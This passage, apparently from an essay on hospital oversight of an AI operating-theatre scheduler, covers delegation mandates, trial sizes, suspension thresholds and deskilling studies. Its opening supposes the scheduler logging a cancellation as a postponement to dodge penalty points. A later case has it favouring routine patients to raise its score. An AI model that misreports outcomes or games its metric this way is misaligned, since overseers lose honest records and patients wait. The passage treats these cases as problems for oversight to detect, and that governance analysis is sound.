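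Proven cheating should therefore count for more than a clean record. If the log shows that the scheduler recorded a cancelled operation as a postponement to avoid 300 penalty points, the board has good reason to suspend the scheduler's other powers until someone finds the cause. The evidence that cheating spreads is too uneven to prove that those powers are unsafe, but it is strong enough to justify checking them.

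### Changing the mandate

Zhu and Cai propose a standard for how much authority to grant, *justified delegation*, which covers the largest class of tasks for which a system can show that it is competent enough, stays within a bounded authorisation, provides evidence of its results and side effects, and returns to a safe state when its assumptions fail. By this standard, a narrow program with strong evidence may deserve wide use within its field, while a more capable one may deserve less authority if people can't easily verify what it does.

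Zhu and Cai offer this as a rule of thumb and have not measured how well it works. Someone still has to decide how much competence is enough. The standard also leaves out the harm caused by waiting. If the scheduler would put patients in a better order, some of them suffer while the hospital collects evidence. Managers who want to skip collecting it can fairly point this out, but they need that evidence to know how large the harm is.

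A hospital can turn the standard into a five-part procedure. First, each extension of the system's authority requires a new grant. The board should vote on endoscopy as a new mandate, with its own measure and limits. Zhu and Cai propose that each grant specify the resource, the permitted operations, the limits on values, the expiry date, the required approvals, and whether the system may pass on its authority.

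The board also needs the right information when it votes. Hill uses the term *formation–authorisation gap* for the difference between the grounds a sound decision requires and the grounds available to the person authorising it. A long report may not close this gap, since a one-page summary can keep a crucial condition that a 60-page report buries. If the scheduler's good results all come from months with no staff shortages, the board's paper should include this fact next to the results.

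The next step is a trial alongside human decisions. For laboratory robots, Zhu and Cai recommend starting with recorded or simulated data, then using harmless materials, then running limited procedures under expert supervision, and finally introducing deliberate faults. A hospital could replay last year's bookings, then run the program without acting on its decisions, then assign weeks at random to the program or to staff, and finally give the program an out-of-date roster.

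The trial has to be long enough to detect the expected benefit. Suppose the hospital performs 200 planned operations a week and cancels 5 per cent on the day. It needs about 1,500 operations under each arrangement, or 15 weeks in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 3 per cent by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a fall to 4 per cent would take about 6,700 under each, or 67 weeks in all, which is longer than a one-year mandate. Both trials should be longer still, because operations in the same week share staff and circumstances.

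An expiry date on the AI's authority shifts the work of gathering evidence and winning a vote from those who want to remove the AI to those who want to keep it. The authority should also expire when the supplier replaces the model.

The board should also set the conditions for suspension before launch, because managers who choose a threshold after a week with 20 cancellations can always explain that week away as unusual. If a normal week has ten cancellations, suspending the scheduler at 16 would cause at least one false alarm in more than nine years out of ten. A threshold of 20 reduces that to about one year in six, and if the cancellation rate doubled, it would trigger a suspension within three weeks about 90 per cent of the time.

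Narrowing the authority should be easier than widening it. A duty manager who notices patients fasting too long could cut the permitted delay from 60 minutes to 20 the same afternoon, but only the board could raise it again. She will sometimes be too cautious, but a few days of extra requests for approval are less serious than letting patients be harmed for that long.

### Deciding who goes first

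The managers' request fails at the first part of the procedure because the new grant has no suitable measure, and the measure in the sample mandate would do harm. Suppose a theatre has a free session of 240 minutes. The scheduler can fill it with three routine patients who need 80 minutes each, or with one patient who has complications and needs 200. The second choice leaves 40 minutes idle and loses 40 points. As long as there are enough routine patients, the scheduler will choose them every time, which will improve its record but leave the patient with complications waiting.

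The managers might instead propose scoring the program by how often it agrees with the surgeons. If it matches them on 95 of 100 rankings, it can imitate them well, including any tendency they have to favour patients who telephone often.

The managers' better argument is that the surgeons have no scored record on this question either, and two surgeons may rank the same patients differently. That is a good reason to adopt a published rule. Surgeons and patients could help the board decide how many points to give for pain, disability and time on the list, and the program could then apply the rule to everyone. The program would have little decision authority over priority, because it would be carrying out a choice people had already made.

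The hospital can separate out two other tasks. The program could forecast which patients will need emergency treatment if they wait another three months. Because of the selective-labels problem, staff could check these forecasts only for patients who do wait, not for those who have surgery early, so the forecasts should remain advice to the surgeons. The hospital could also give the program limited authority to choose the order among patients whom the surgeons consider equally urgent, provided that nobody waits more than two weeks longer as a result. It could test the program's ordering against the surgeons' own by comparing idle time and the longest waits.

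A trial of the full ranking that had no effect on patients would still be useful. The program could rank 200 people on the waiting list, and the surgeons could look at the cases where they disagreed with it. Some disagreements would reveal missing information, and others would reveal priorities the surgeons had never written down. The board could then decide whether to include those priorities in the rule.

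### When nobody can take over

A board may be unable to withdraw a program's authority even if the mandate includes an expiry date and a stop order. Suppose three of the four people who used to write the schedules have left, and a replacement needs six months of training. A 60-day notice period, like the one in Vancouver's traffic-signal pilot, would be four months too short. The supplier may also keep the logs and forecasts in a format that only its software can read. If people last ran the theatres without the program three years ago, nobody knows how well they would do it now.

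The staff who remain may also have lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software that marks possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

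The study covered only examinations in which doctors worked without the software. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) amounts to one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in about every 17 examinations.

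The review calls the result an early signal. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, the two periods were short, and all the centres were in one country. The patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may already have been falling for some other reason.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used similar software. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a result doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory.

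| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rise was statistically significant only among inexperienced doctors, and only while they used the software. After the software was removed, almost none of that rise remained once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The doctors had learned little from the software, though they had not lost skill.

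The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software.

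If that explanation is right, staff who write the schedule only in randomly chosen weeks are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and may do worse than they would if they did the job all the time. The hospital's trials would then make the scheduler look better than it is. The hospital should therefore measure how well its staff write the schedule for several months before launch, and keep those figures.

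Neither study shows what happens under full decision authority. The endoscopists still examined every patient themselves, with or without the software. People who hand over scheduling stop doing it, so they could lose more skill than the endoscopists did.

A hospital can find out whether withdrawal is still possible by practising it. Once a year it could switch the scheduler off for two weeks, have staff run the theatres from the hospital's own copy of the data, and compare overtime and cancellations with the figures from before launch. If the staff cannot manage, the board should hire and train people before it considers giving the scheduler more authority, and the supplier should not be able to renew its contract by arguing that nobody else can do the work.
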